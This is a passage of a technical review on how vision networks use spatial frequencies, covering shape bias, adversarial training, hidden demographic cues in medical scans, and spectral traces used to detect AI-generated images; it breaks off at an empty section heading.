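Networks with narrower bands tended to have a higher shape bias. The band's width alone accounted for 29 percent of the variation in shape bias, and its width, centre and peak sensitivity to noise together accounted for 51 percent. But the networks varied widely in architecture and training data, so these correlations could reflect other differences between them.

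Adversarial training is the one factor whose effect Subramanian and colleagues could isolate, because they compared versions of one ResNet-50 that differed only in the strength of that training. Stronger adversarial training widened the frequency band. The band may have widened towards coarse frequencies rather than fine detail, since Yin and colleagues' heat maps show that adversarially trained networks are slightly more sensitive to coarse frequencies.

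*Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) identifies a flaw in counting a frequency band as critical when noise lowers accuracy to 50 percent. Adversarially trained networks do badly on low-contrast images even without noise. If such a network starts at 55 percent accuracy, a band counts as critical after a loss of only 6 points, whereas a network that starts at 90 percent has to lose 40. A weakness with low contrast can therefore be mistaken for sensitivity to every frequency.

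They therefore divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on the noise-free, low-contrast images. They also used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images per condition and all 1,000 classes, rather than about 30 images and 16 classes. Their measurements did not correlate with those from the original method. Among the adversarially trained networks, those with wider bands were still more robust, so the flaw doesn't account for that link.

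### Forty-eight networks with one architecture

Gavrikov and Keuper criticize earlier studies for mixing architectures, relying on a single benchmark and preparing test images inconsistently. They study 48 versions of ResNet-50, all trained only on ImageNet. The versions differ only in how they were trained, such as with various augmentations, adversarial training, contrastive learning or newer training recipes.

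Gavrikov and Keuper measured frequency bias with filters that cut at 10, 20, 30 and 40 percent of the frequency scale. The low-frequency bias is average accuracy on low-pass images divided by accuracy on ordinary ones, and the high-frequency bias is the same ratio for high-pass images. The table lists their rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A dash means no statistically significant correlation.

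| Measure | Ordinary photographs | Corrupted or unusually hard photographs | Drawings and other renditions | Adversarial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape bias | −0.76 | −0.53 | – | 0.47 |
| Low-frequency bias | – | – | 0.29 | 0.73 |
| High-frequency bias | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.40 |
| Width of critical band | −0.72 | −0.76 | −0.31 | 0.49 |

No measure correlates in the same direction in all four columns. A higher shape bias, which should make a network more like people, goes with lower accuracy on ordinary photographs. Networks that can use some fine detail do better on everything except adversarial attacks. They do better even on drawings, which lack much of the texture of photographs, and this is hard to reconcile with the idea that fine detail is only a shortcut. Gavrikov and Keuper still consider frequency shortcuts a possible explanation, but think it unlikely that such different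 test sets all share the same ones.

The benefit also levels off quickly. Even the network with the strongest high-frequency bias recognized only 9 percent of the high-pass images on average, so the correlation reflects the difference between networks that have a little of this ability and networks that have none.

High-frequency bias correlates negatively with adversarial accuracy overall because the adversarially trained networks are robust and have almost no high-frequency bias. Among the other networks the correlation is positive, at 0.53, so those that relied more on fine detail were, if anything, slightly harder to fool with the very small perturbations in this test.

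Augmentation had mixed effects. Some methods gave networks a strong high-frequency bias, but the network with the best low-frequency performance was also trained with augmentation. Newer training recipes improved performance mostly on high-pass images, with little change on low-pass images.

### Changing the objective or the kind of image

*What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared two transformers with the same architecture and ImageNet training photographs, one trained by contrastive learning and the other by masked-image learning. The contrastive network's internal maps had much weaker high frequencies. High-frequency noise lowered its accuracy less, and it had a higher shape bias than both the masked-image network and one trained on labels.

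A plausible reason is that contrastive learning rewards recognizing the whole image, whereas filling in a hidden patch requires local detail. The same result could also come from differences in how the two methods alter their training images, since contrastive methods often blur them. The pattern may not hold for convolutional networks. Gavrikov and Keuper's contrastive ResNet-50s did worse than the ordinary one on low-pass images and about equally well on high-pass images.

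Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on different kinds of images, using a basic training recipe. Smoothing away texture barely affected networks trained on everyday photographs but substantially lowered accuracy on all five satellite and aerial data sets. Fields and residential areas differ more in surface pattern than in outline, so texture helps define these classes. Networks trained on medical images depended more on colour.

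### Does the reliance disappear at scale?

People online sometimes claim that reliance on high frequencies is a quirk of small convolutional networks and disappears in large models. They usually cite ViT-22B, a transformer with 22 billion weights. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports that this model has a shape bias of 87 percent, compared with 96 percent for people and 20 to 30 percent for most earlier networks.

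ViT-22B's shape bias of 87 percent is a large increase, but shape bias doesn't measure spatial frequency. In Gavrikov and Keuper's study, a network trained on style-transfer images had a shape bias of 0.81, against 0.21 for the ordinary network, yet it kept less of its accuracy on low-pass images (0.56 against 0.63). ViT-22B was also pretrained on about four billion images, so its size alone may not explain the increase. Fine-tuning resolution mattered too. The 87 percent is for a version fine-tuned on 384-pixel images, while among versions of the same pretrained network, the one fine-tuned at 224 pixels was the most robust out-of-distribution and the one at 560 pixels made the most human-like errors.

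More data alone is not enough to raise shape bias. Gavrikov and Keuper tested a ResNet-50 trained on 100 million additional photographs. It was generally more accurate than the ordinary version but had the same shape bias, 0.21.

*ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (Vishniakov, Shen and Liu, 2023) is one of the better-controlled comparisons of architectures. It compares a ConvNeXt with a transformer that has nearly the same size, computation and ImageNet accuracy, first with both trained on labels and then with both trained with CLIP on 400 million captioned images. The transformer had the higher shape bias in both pairs, but the gap was much smaller with CLIP training. CLIP training raised shape bias by 7 percent in one architecture and 12 percent in the other, but neither exceeded 46.4 percent.

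CLIP training changes both the data and the objective, so this result doesn't show which of them is responsible. The CLIP networks did better on drawings and other renditions, but the networks trained on labels did better on most of the other ImageNet robustness tests. The label-trained networks had an advantage on those tests because they had been fine-tuned on the same classes.

*Beyond Compression*, a June 2026 study of CLIP and DINOv2 by Kitessa and Zhao, tested whether large transformers discard fine detail, which would make it hard to recover from their later layers. The study applied its linear readout at several depths to predict the share of an image's energy in each of 12 frequency bands. For ImageNet, the average correlation between predicted and true shares was 0.26 to 0.38 after the first step, 0.71 to 0.76 in the middle of the network, and 0.52 to 0.60 at the last layer.

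The drop after the middle was about the same in every band, so these transformers do not selectively lose fine detail with depth, contrary to what a simple low-pass account would predict. Kitessa and Zhao attribute the low starting values to the patches, which they compare to a low-pass filter. But a linear readout would recover energy poorly from the first step even if that step preserved every pixel, because the step is linear and energy is not a linear function of the pixels. Swapping light and dark in an image reverses the part of the step's output that depends on the pattern, but leaves the energy in every band unchanged.

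The study also measures the amount of fine detail in an image but not the patterns that detail forms, and a network could infer the amount by recognizing grass or sky. Its larger CLIP model, which also used smaller patches, gave slightly lower correlations than the smaller one in the middle and last layers. This difference doesn't indicate an effect of scale, because it is small and could come from the change in patch size.

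A network can also represent fine detail without relying on it. *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (2026) removed high frequencies from the internal features of three networks that outline objects in images. On one data set, the transformer's features had the largest share of high-frequency energy, yet its score fell by only 0.6 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for the convolutional network. The result comes from a single training run per network, and the size of the effect varied greatly between data sets.

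Fine detail can still distract large multimodal models, which take both images and text. In *SMSP*, Tu, Yang and colleagues (March 2026) hid digits, letters and Chinese characters as coarse patterns within detailed backgrounds. Six models read 88 to 98 percent of the characters correctly on plain white, but only 1 to 29 percent on noise textures and 3 to 5 percent in realistic scenes. Ten people read at least 99 percent on either of these backgrounds.

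Tu and colleagues traced the problem to what they call high-frequency attention bias. In a CLIP-type encoder, a common component of such models, only 59.6 percent of the areas that received the most attention fell on the hidden characters. Removing high frequencies raised the share to 73.7 percent, and then shrinking the filtered image onto a white canvas raised it to 88.3 percent. The full method, which gives the model several filtered and shrunken copies, raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 13 to 84 percent.

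Frequency probably doesn't fully explain the failures, because the models had more trouble with larger characters, and shrinking an image also makes the characters smaller. The comparison also favours people. The backgrounds distracted them at first too, but they could squint or step back, while the models received one fixed image. Because the backgrounds are easy to see, the failures are not evidence that the models use imperceptible features.

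The experiment compared two sizes of model in the Qwen3-VL family, and having about thirty times as many weights made little difference. The version with 235 billion weights read 20.0 percent of the characters in noise and 4.4 percent of those in scenes, while the version with 8 billion read 16.7 and 3.8 percent. All six models in the experiment date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

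## Medical images: hidden signal that predicts, and what relying on it costs

A pattern that predicts the label of a medical image may come from the patient's body, but it may also come from the scanner, the way staff position patients, or the mix of patients a hospital treats. We can't tell these sources apart by measuring accuracy on more images from the same collection. Testing at a new hospital, matching the patients, or measuring the anatomy can help.

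### Fragile features in five kinds of scan

In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. The tasks use microscope images of tissue (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). The perturbations changed each pixel value by at most 4/255. The researchers report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that a common diagnosis doesn't dominate the score.

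A network trained only on the perturbed, relabelled images scored 59.2 percent on ordinary PathMNIST images, compared with 11 percent for guessing. On PneumoniaMNIST it scored 81.6 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Scores on the other three tasks were also well above chance, as were scores on all five when the researchers raised the perturbation limit to 8/255.

The scores don't show how much non-robust features contribute by themselves, because visible features can leak into random-target perturbations and Mouton and colleagues did not run the fixed-target version. Their conclusion that these networks must have used non-robust features alone is therefore too strong.

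To estimate what such features add to an ordinary network, the researchers trained other networks adversarially and compared them with ordinary ones on unaltered images and on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same images with simulated noise, blur, compression, contrast changes and other faults.

| Training and test | PathMNIST | OctMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, unaltered images | 88.6% | 82.9% |
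| Adversarial training, unaltered images | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary training, corrupted images | 24.9% | 27.7% |
| Adversarial training, corrupted images | 45.8% | 60.9% |
| Adversarial training, AutoAttack at 4/255 | 57.5% | 59.0% |

Adversarial training lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points on ordinary PathMNIST images and raised it by 21 on corrupted ones. On OctMNIST, it lowered accuracy by 10 points on ordinary images and raised it by 33 on corrupted ones. The ordinary network scored 27.7 percent on corrupted OctMNIST scans, barely better than the 25 percent expected from guessing among four classes. The adversarially trained network would therefore be a much better choice for a hospital that expected noisy or blurred scans, but it would be less accurate for one that expected its images to match the training data.

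PneumoniaMNIST was the exception, because adversarial training did not give the best result on its corrupted images and the network trained on perturbed images also did well on them. That network scored 81.6 percent on unaltered images, close to the adversarially trained network's 83.7 percent. It may have learned features that an attacker can easily reverse but that blur or noise does not easily destroy. Leakage of visible features would produce the same result.

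The size of the benefit also depends on which faults the test includes. In Yin and colleagues' tests, adversarial training lowered accuracy on foggy images, so a different mixture of faults could give a smaller average gain. Mouton and colleagues did not try training on images with similar faults, which might have closed some of the gap with fewer drawbacks. They used one convolutional architecture and images of only 32 × 32 pixels, and they acknowledge that artificial corruptions cannot replace independently collected images.

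### Sex in a photograph of the retina

Research on retinal photographs has gone further in testing whether a hidden cue comes from the patient. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on photographs of the back of the eye from 284,335 patients. The networks predicted sex with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen man's photograph had a 97% chance of getting a higher score for "male" than a randomly chosen woman's. Guessing would give 50%.

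The AUC was 0.97 in two very different groups of new patients. One came from UK Biobank, a British health study whose participants were mostly white and did not have diabetes. The other came from EyePACS, an American screening service whose patients were mostly Hispanic and diabetic. UK Biobank used a single camera model, while EyePACS clinics used several. But the networks had trained on other patients from both sources, so they could have learned a separate cue for each.

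In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict sex from UK Biobank photographs and tested it on 252 photographs from outside that collection. Accuracy fell from 86.5 to 78.6 percent, according to the review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*. Korot and colleagues found that the model classified 85.4 percent of the healthy eyes correctly, but only 69.4 percent of eyes with disease of the fovea, the small pit that gives the sharpest vision.

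Most of the drop therefore came from diseased eyes, not from the change of source. This is consistent with the model using anatomy that disease can damage, although 252 photographs are a small sample and disease also changes an image in other ways. *Effects of age, sex, and axial length on macular structure and perfusion* supports an anatomical explanation, reporting that women have thinner retinas than men across the macula, the area around the fovea, even after adjusting for eye length. A photograph doesn't measure thickness directly, so the networks may use a different cue.

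Poplin and colleagues looked for the cue with attention maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network. For predictions of sex, the maps mainly highlighted the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. These maps came from separately trained networks that were smaller and less accurate, so they may miss what the best network used. A map also gives only a location, so it can't show whether the network responds to the disc's colour, its shape or the vessels crossing it.

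Ipek Oruc's group at the University of British Columbia tried to turn such clues into differences that people could check. As *Leveraging AI to accelerate scientific discoveries* reports, the group tested nine hypotheses on new data and confirmed five. Men's eyes had longer retinal vessels, with more branches and junctions. Their vessels also covered a larger area in the upper outer quarter of the retina, and the region around the optic disc was darker.

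The group then taught these differences to 26 ophthalmologists. Before training, they did no better than chance or than 31 non-experts. Training improved the ophthalmologists' performance by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect. They had missed the cue because they did not know what to look for, not because vessels and dark regions are too fine or faint to see.

These five differences probably don't account for everything the best networks use. The group's network had an AUC of 0.73, compared with the 0.97 that Poplin and colleagues reached with several hundred times as many training images. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a later study of residents of the Japanese island of Kumejima, still calls the features behind the 0.97 result elusive.

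Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) followed up by testing whether diabetic eye disease itself looks different in men and women (*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*). They selected 2,967 photographs so that the sexes were similar in age, ethnicity, disease severity and blood-sugar control. A network first trained on everyday photographs predicted sex with an AUC of 0.72, and one first trained to recognize sex in healthy eyes reached 0.75. Differences in the four matched factors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the prediction.

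The networks' maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. Delavari and colleagues suggest that women may be more prone to swelling of the macula, and men to the growth of abnormal new vessels. This is a hypothesis, since the maps don't identify the lesions. They also suggest that diseased eyes may contain extra signs of sex, because the network for diseased eyes scored 0.75, slightly better than the 0.73 of their earlier network for healthy eyes. But the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, and the network that scored 0.75 had already been trained on healthy eyes.

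### Recorded race in an X-ray

Networks can also predict a patient's recorded race from X-rays, but here researchers have not found an anatomical cue. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) used self-reported race, which they treat as a social category and not a genetic one. Networks trained on one of three chest X-ray collections distinguished each group of patients (Asian, Black and White) from the others with AUCs of 0.97 to 0.99. When the researchers tested each network on the other two collections, the AUCs were 0.91 to 0.98. The AUCs were 0.87 to 0.96 for CT scans and 0.81 for mammograms. Radiologists widely believe that they can't do this task, but the study did not test them.

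Gichoya and colleagues filtered the images to find out which spatial frequencies carry the information about race, training and testing each network on images filtered the same way. With low-pass images, performance dropped markedly only when the filter removed everything above about 5 cycles per image, keeping a circle of frequencies about 10 wide. With high-pass images, performance stayed high even when the filter removed everything up to 50 cycles, a circle 100 wide. The radiologists on the team could not recognize some of these high-pass images as X-rays. A caption in *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the study, confuses diameter with radius, so the cut-offs may be twice as high.

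Coarse structure and fine detail each contain enough information to predict race, so the cue is not specifically high-frequency. The study did not use adversarial perturbations, so it also does not show that the cue is non-robust.

In another test in the preprint, only the test images were blurred, and the AUC fell to between 0.64 and 0.72. A network trained on ordinary X-rays therefore seems to depend on detail that a network trained on low-pass images doesn't need. The comparison is inexact because the blur and the low-pass filters may have differed in strength.

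Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, studied an even simpler cue, the number of pixels at each shade of grey. These counts don't record where the pixels are, so they have no spatial frequency. They were still enough to predict race, according to Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*.

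Gichoya and colleagues checked several possible explanations. In the first four rows of the table, a model predicted race from the suspected cause alone, without the image. In the last two, it received the image with the suspected cause removed.

| Suspected source | What the model received | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease | Diagnostic labels | 0.61 at most |
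| Breast tissue | Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Several factors together | Age, sex, disease and body size | 0.65 at most |
| Dense bone | X-rays with the brightest pixels clipped | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| One part of the chest | X-rays with any one ninth blanked out | 0.90 to 0.91 |

None of these factors alone comes close to explaining the result. The tests are less conclusive about combinations of factors, since a few recorded measurements capture much less about a body than an X-ray does. Disease may also matter more than the labels suggest. When the researchers balanced diseases in the training data, the AUC fell to 0.75, though balancing may also have left fewer training images.

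Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital could still predict race, which is evidence against a quirk of one scanner as the explanation. But this result doesn't rule out a practice common to many hospitals. In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that technical settings affect the prediction. Sutariya and Petersen describe the view (whether the beam enters from the front or the back) as a major contributor. Staff often take front-entry images with portable machines when patients are too ill to stand. If that happens more often in one racial group, a network can use the view to help predict race, even without any difference in anatomy.

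*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from heart ultrasound videos, including videos from another institution. They predicted race less accurately, and did not do so well at the other institution. The researchers' experiments suggest that in the race task, the networks were predicting other characteristics that differed between the racial groups. Age and sex have known effects on the heart's structure, but standard ultrasound measurements hardly vary with race.

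### Being able to read race and using it

A model that diagnoses disease could treat racial groups differently without doctors noticing, because they can't see the cue. The model would have to use the information about race as well as contain it. As evidence, the preprint reports that a new output layer could predict race from the features of a network trained only to detect disease, with AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86.

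Sutariya and Petersen repeated this kind of test with one frontal X-ray per patient and standard augmentation, and got an AUC of only 0.64. They also cite Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in the features of a network trained on everyday photographs as in those of a diagnostic network. The network trained on photographs was never trained to diagnose, so being able to extract race from a model's features is weak evidence that its diagnoses depend on race.

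Cropping the images to the lungs made race slightly harder to predict on X-rays from another hospital, where the AUC fell from 0.623 to 0.593. The AUC for diagnosis on those X-rays barely changed, from 0.742 to 0.738. At the original hospital, cropping made no difference to how well race could be predicted.

MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* (2024) reports that the models best at predicting demographics also had the largest gaps in diagnostic performance between groups. The researchers suspected that the models were using demographic shortcuts to make diagnoses. The correlation across models doesn't prove this, because the same differences between groups of patients could produce both results.

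*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) examined the errors of 117 chest X-ray models. Each model gives an image a score and reports a disease if the score is above a threshold. Suppose a model scores every patient in one group 0.1 too high. The AUC within that group stays the same, because it depends only on how well the scores rank sick patients above healthy ones. But more of the group's healthy patients are now falsely reported as having the disease, because their scores exceed the threshold.

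When the researchers pooled data from two American hospitals, the racial groups with the most and fewest false alarms differed by a median of 21 per 100 X-rays without the disease. The median difference was 12 within one hospital and 6 within the other. Much of the pooled gap could therefore reflect differences between the hospitals, which treated different proportions of each group. Differences in AUC between the groups were statistically significant for 40 models in the pooled data but for none within either hospital. But the groups were small enough that the tests could have missed AUC differences of several hundredths.

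The view does not explain all of the remaining gap. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients of similar age who were imaged at the same hospital in the same view, the difference in false alarms was still significant for 88 of the 117 models. They found the same general pattern when they trained simple classifiers on the outputs of a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. Unequal errors can therefore occur even when a network hasn't learned a hidden racial feature. The study did not identify the causes, which could include differences in disease or in the accuracy of the labels.

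Hospitals may be able to reduce the gap without retraining the model by changing the threshold for each group, but fewer false alarms can mean more missed disease. The models tended to miss the most disease in the racial group with the fewest false alarms. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* explains that a false "healthy" result is especially harmful because the patient may not get treatment when they need it. Finding these gaps in errors requires comparing results by recorded race, so Gichoya and colleagues recommend including race in medical data sets where possible.

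## Detectors of AI-generated images and the traces of upsampling

A detector of AI-generated images has to find traces of the machine that produced the image, which a network that diagnoses disease should ignore. Many of these traces are too faint for people to notice, and some of the most regular come from upsampling, the step in which a generator turns a small grid of numbers into a larger one. But a detector can also score well by responding to a trace that has little to do with whether the image is generated.

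### What enlarging a grid does to its spectrum

The Fourier transform of a row of two values, [3, 1], gives the spectrum [4, 2]. The first entry is the sum, 3 + 1 = 4, which measures the constant part. The second is the difference, 3 − 1 = 2, which measures the part that alternates from one value to the next.

A simple way to double the length of the row is to put a zero after each value, which gives [3, 0, 1, 0]. The longer row has entries for 0, 1, 2 and 3 cycles:

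- 0 cycles: 3 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 4
- 1 cycle: 3 − 1 = 2
- 2 cycles: 3 − 0 + 1 − 0 = 4
- 3 cycles: 3 − 1 = 2

The new spectrum, [4, 2, 4, 2], is the old one written twice. With four values, the finest pattern has 2 cycles (the entry for 3 mirrors the entry for 1), so the constant part of the original row now has an equally strong copy at the highest frequency. The same happens to a row of any length N, because the zeros add nothing to the sums, and at the positions of the original values, a wave with k + N cycles has the same values as a wave with k cycles. Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020) call this method "bed of nails" in *Watch your Up-Convolution* and point out that a later filter has to remove the copies.

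Nearest-neighbour enlargement repeats each value, giving [3, 3, 1, 1], which is the same as inserting zeros and then adding to each value the one on its left. The amplitudes become 8, 2.8, 0 and 2.8, so the copy at 2 cycles is gone. In a longer row, repetition weakens the copies but does not remove them all. For example, repeating the values of [1, 0, −1, 0], a wave with 1 cycle, gives [1, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, 0, 0], which also contains a wave with 3 cycles at 41 percent of the amplitude of the 1-cycle wave. In a picture, such copies look like blocky steps. Smoothing the result with weights in the ratio 1:2:1 cuts the copy to 7 percent of the 1-cycle wave's amplitude, and 1:4:6:4:1 cuts it to 1 percent.

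Smoothing also weakens the finest detail from the small grid. An enlarged image can therefore have too much or too little power at high frequencies, depending on the enlargement method.

### Checkerboards and decoders

Inserting zeros in both dimensions leaves one pixel in four with its original value. A flat grey area becomes a lattice of dots, which is the sum of four equally strong patterns: flat grey, vertical stripes, horizontal stripes and a checkerboard. The stripes and the checkerboard are as fine as the pixels allow.

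Many early generators used transposed convolution, which inserts zeros between pixels and slides a small grid of learned weights over the result. If the weights in a single row are a, b and c, a pixel at an original position equals b times one value, and a pixel at an inserted position equals a times one neighbour plus c times the other. A flat area stays flat only if b = a + c. Training can bring the weights close to this balance but does not enforce it, and a small mismatch leaves faint stripes or a checkerboard. A generator that doubles its resolution several times also copies the traces left by earlier stages, which produces a regular grid of bright points in the spectrum.

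In principle, later layers could learn to remove the copies. Durall and colleagues tested this by training a small network to restore photographs they had shrunk by half. Even with a loss term that penalized errors in the spectrum, the network could not correct those errors with one or three layers of 3 × 3 filters. Three layers of 5 × 5 filters removed most of the error.

Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, generate images in a compressed form. They use an autoencoder, which has an encoder network that compresses a picture and a decoder network that turns the result back into pixels. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8 and keeps four numbers per position, which reduces a 512-by-512 picture from 786,432 numbers to 16,384. The diffusion process generates a new set of these compressed numbers, and the decoder enlarges it into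 a full-size picture.

The decoder also loses camera noise. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, attribute this to training that reduces squared error. The decoder minimizes this error by replacing anything the compressed version leaves out with its average, which for random noise is zero. Real autoencoders learn from other losses too, but the researchers still found the largest errors where images had the most fine detail, even in the newer SDXL and FLUX.1.

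### Early spectral detectors

The first spectral detectors mostly targeted generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images* (Dzanic, Shah and Witherden, 2019) found that the power of generated images levelled off at the highest frequencies instead of continuing to fall. The paper's classifier reached up to 99.2 percent accuracy on a set of 5,000 images after training on as few as eight.

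Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, averaged the spectra of 10,000 images from each of four GANs and often saw a grid-like pattern. Some of these GANs used nearest-neighbour or smoothed upsampling, which designers had adopted to remove visible checkerboards. To test whether upsampling caused the pattern, the researchers trained three versions of StyleGAN on pictures of bedrooms, changing only the upsampling method. The traces were weaker with 1:2:1 smoothing than with nearest-neighbour upsampling, and weaker still with 1:4:6:4:1 smoothing, as expected from the arithmetic above. Durall and colleagues identified generated faces with up to 100 percent accuracy using only the total power at each frequency, regardless of orientation.

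In *A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung (2021) replaced the zero insertion in a GAN's last upsampling stage. This removed most of the difference between generated and real images in how power falls with frequency. The result challenged the belief that CNN-based generators inevitably get the high frequencies wrong. Roy and Minu (2026) report in *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection* that another team repeated the test on eight architectures with the same result. The flat high-frequency end of the spectrum is therefore evidence of one design choice, and anyone who can retrain the generator can remove it.

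### Traces in current generators

Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SlopeGuard*, measured how steeply amplitude falls with frequency in 1,000 real and 1,000 generated images for each of eight newer generators. The slope was steeper than in real images for some generators and shallower for others, and the ranges for real and generated images overlapped, so no single threshold separates the two.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, also found that some generators produce too much power at high frequencies and others too little. But images from GANs, diffusion models and autoregressive models (which build an image piece by piece) all show a rise in power just before the highest frequency, where the power in real photographs keeps falling. They call this rise spectral tail uplift. When they passed real photographs through Stable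 Diffusion's autoencoder, power rose by about 38 percent from the lowest point of the tail to its end. The uplift also occurs in generators that don't insert zeros in their last upsampling stage.

Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute the uplift to activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps between a network's layers. A nonlinear step creates new frequencies, while a linear filter can only strengthen or weaken those already present. For instance, squaring a wave with k cycles gives a constant plus a wave with 2k cycles. On a base-10 logarithmic scale, the uplift for photographs fell from 0.14 to 0.00 when the researchers removed the activation functions from the autoencoder, and to 0.06 when they kept the functions but replaced the trained weights with random ones. Eight other autoencoders behaved similarly.

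Upsampling alone is therefore not enough to cause the uplift. It is less clear why the new frequencies should collect at the end of the spectrum. The theorems apply to continuous signals, but on a pixel grid, a frequency above the limit reappears as a lower one. For example, in a row of 224 pixels, doubling 100 cycles gives 200, which is indistinguishable from 24. Removing the activation functions also changes far more than the end of the spectrum, because the network's weights were trained with them in place.

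Roy and Minu trained classifiers on only the amplitude spectra of real photographs and of images from five generators, including DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3. The best classifier was 85.5 percent accurate, even though the training data included images from all five generators. That is well below the scores reported in 2020, but they first resized every image to 224 pixels, which may have damaged the traces of upsampling.

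### Learning the wrong difference

Suppose the real pictures in a training set are JPEG files and the generated ones are lossless PNG files. JPEG compression leaves a faint pattern of blocks, so a detector can do very well by learning to label images with this pattern as real. It will then fail on a generated image saved as a JPEG.

A detector can also learn to predict the label from the size or subject of the images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* that collections of generated images often have characteristic dimensions. Resizing the real photographs to match does not fully solve the problem, because it leaves traces only in the real images. Enlarging a real photograph, for example, adds upsampling copies to it.

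Aligned training avoids these differences by making each "generated" image from a real one. Rajan, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Aligned Datasets Improve Detection of Latent Diffusion-Generated Images*, pass photographs through the autoencoder of a latent diffusion model, without generating new content, and train a detector called AlignedForensics to separate the results from the originals. Both versions have the same subject and size, so they differ mainly in what the autoencoder changed. The researchers also train a detector on computer-drawn textures instead of photographs, to show that the difference within each pair matters more than what the images depict.

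Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, also reduce differences in pixel values and frequency content. They trained their detector, DDA, only on reconstructions made with Stable Diffusion 2.1. On other diffusion models, it beat the next best detector by 7.7 percent in accuracy on generated images. Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, use Stable Diffusion to regenerate each picture with the original as a guide, so the training images contain traces of the diffusion process as well as the decoder. They report that their detector, B-Free, improved on earlier ones across 27 generators.

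Li, Zhang and colleagues compared published detectors on nine benchmarks. Six detectors trained on unaligned data averaged at most 65 percent, while AlignedForensics averaged 74 percent and DDA 90 percent. The detectors use different pretrained networks, so alignment may not explain the whole gap. The table gives balanced accuracy for several generators. For the last column, the researchers retrained DDA with DINOv3, a newer pretrained network.

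| Source of generated images | AlignedForensics | DDA | DDA with DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99.7% | 98.7% | 97.8% |
| Midjourney | 96.2% | 95.6% | 96.8% |
| ADM | 51.6% | 89.5% | 97.0% |
| GLIDE | 55.6% | 89.6% | 97.5% |
| BigGAN | 51.2% | 91.0% | 91.3% |
| CycleGAN | 49.5% | 72.5% | 90.8% |
| StyleGAN faces from whichfaceisreal.com | 50.0% | 52.1% | 91.8% |

ADM and GLIDE are diffusion models that produce pixels directly, and the generators in the last three rows are GANs. AlignedForensics did little or no better than guessing on all five. The real and fake images in its training data matched in content and size, but it had learned to detect the trace of one kind of decoder, which these five generators don't use.

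Chen and colleagues suggest that DDA has learned a universal upsampling artifact. Its scores on ADM, GLIDE and BigGAN fit this idea, but its near-chance score on StyleGAN faces does not, because StyleGAN also upsamples. The jump from 52.1 to 91.8 percent with DINOv3 suggests that what a detector learns from aligned images depends heavily on the network it starts from.

Li, Yang and colleagues use the term "artifact bias" for a detector's reliance on the traces of a single process. They trained one detector on autoencoder reconstructions and another on photographs degraded and then restored with SRGAN, a GAN for enlarging images. The detector trained on autoencoder images was better at detecting images from diffusion models, while the one trained on SRGAN images was better at detecting images from GANs.

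Training a single detector on both kinds of image did not reliably combine the strengths of training on each. Li, Yang and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the weight updates from the two kinds. However, the average cosine similarity between these updates was 0.015, and it was negative in only 14 of 50 batches. A value so close to zero suggests two nearly unrelated tasks more than two opposed ones, and is also hard to reconcile with a universal artifact. The researchers instead train two networks separately and then learn how to combine their features.

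### Putting the original pixels back

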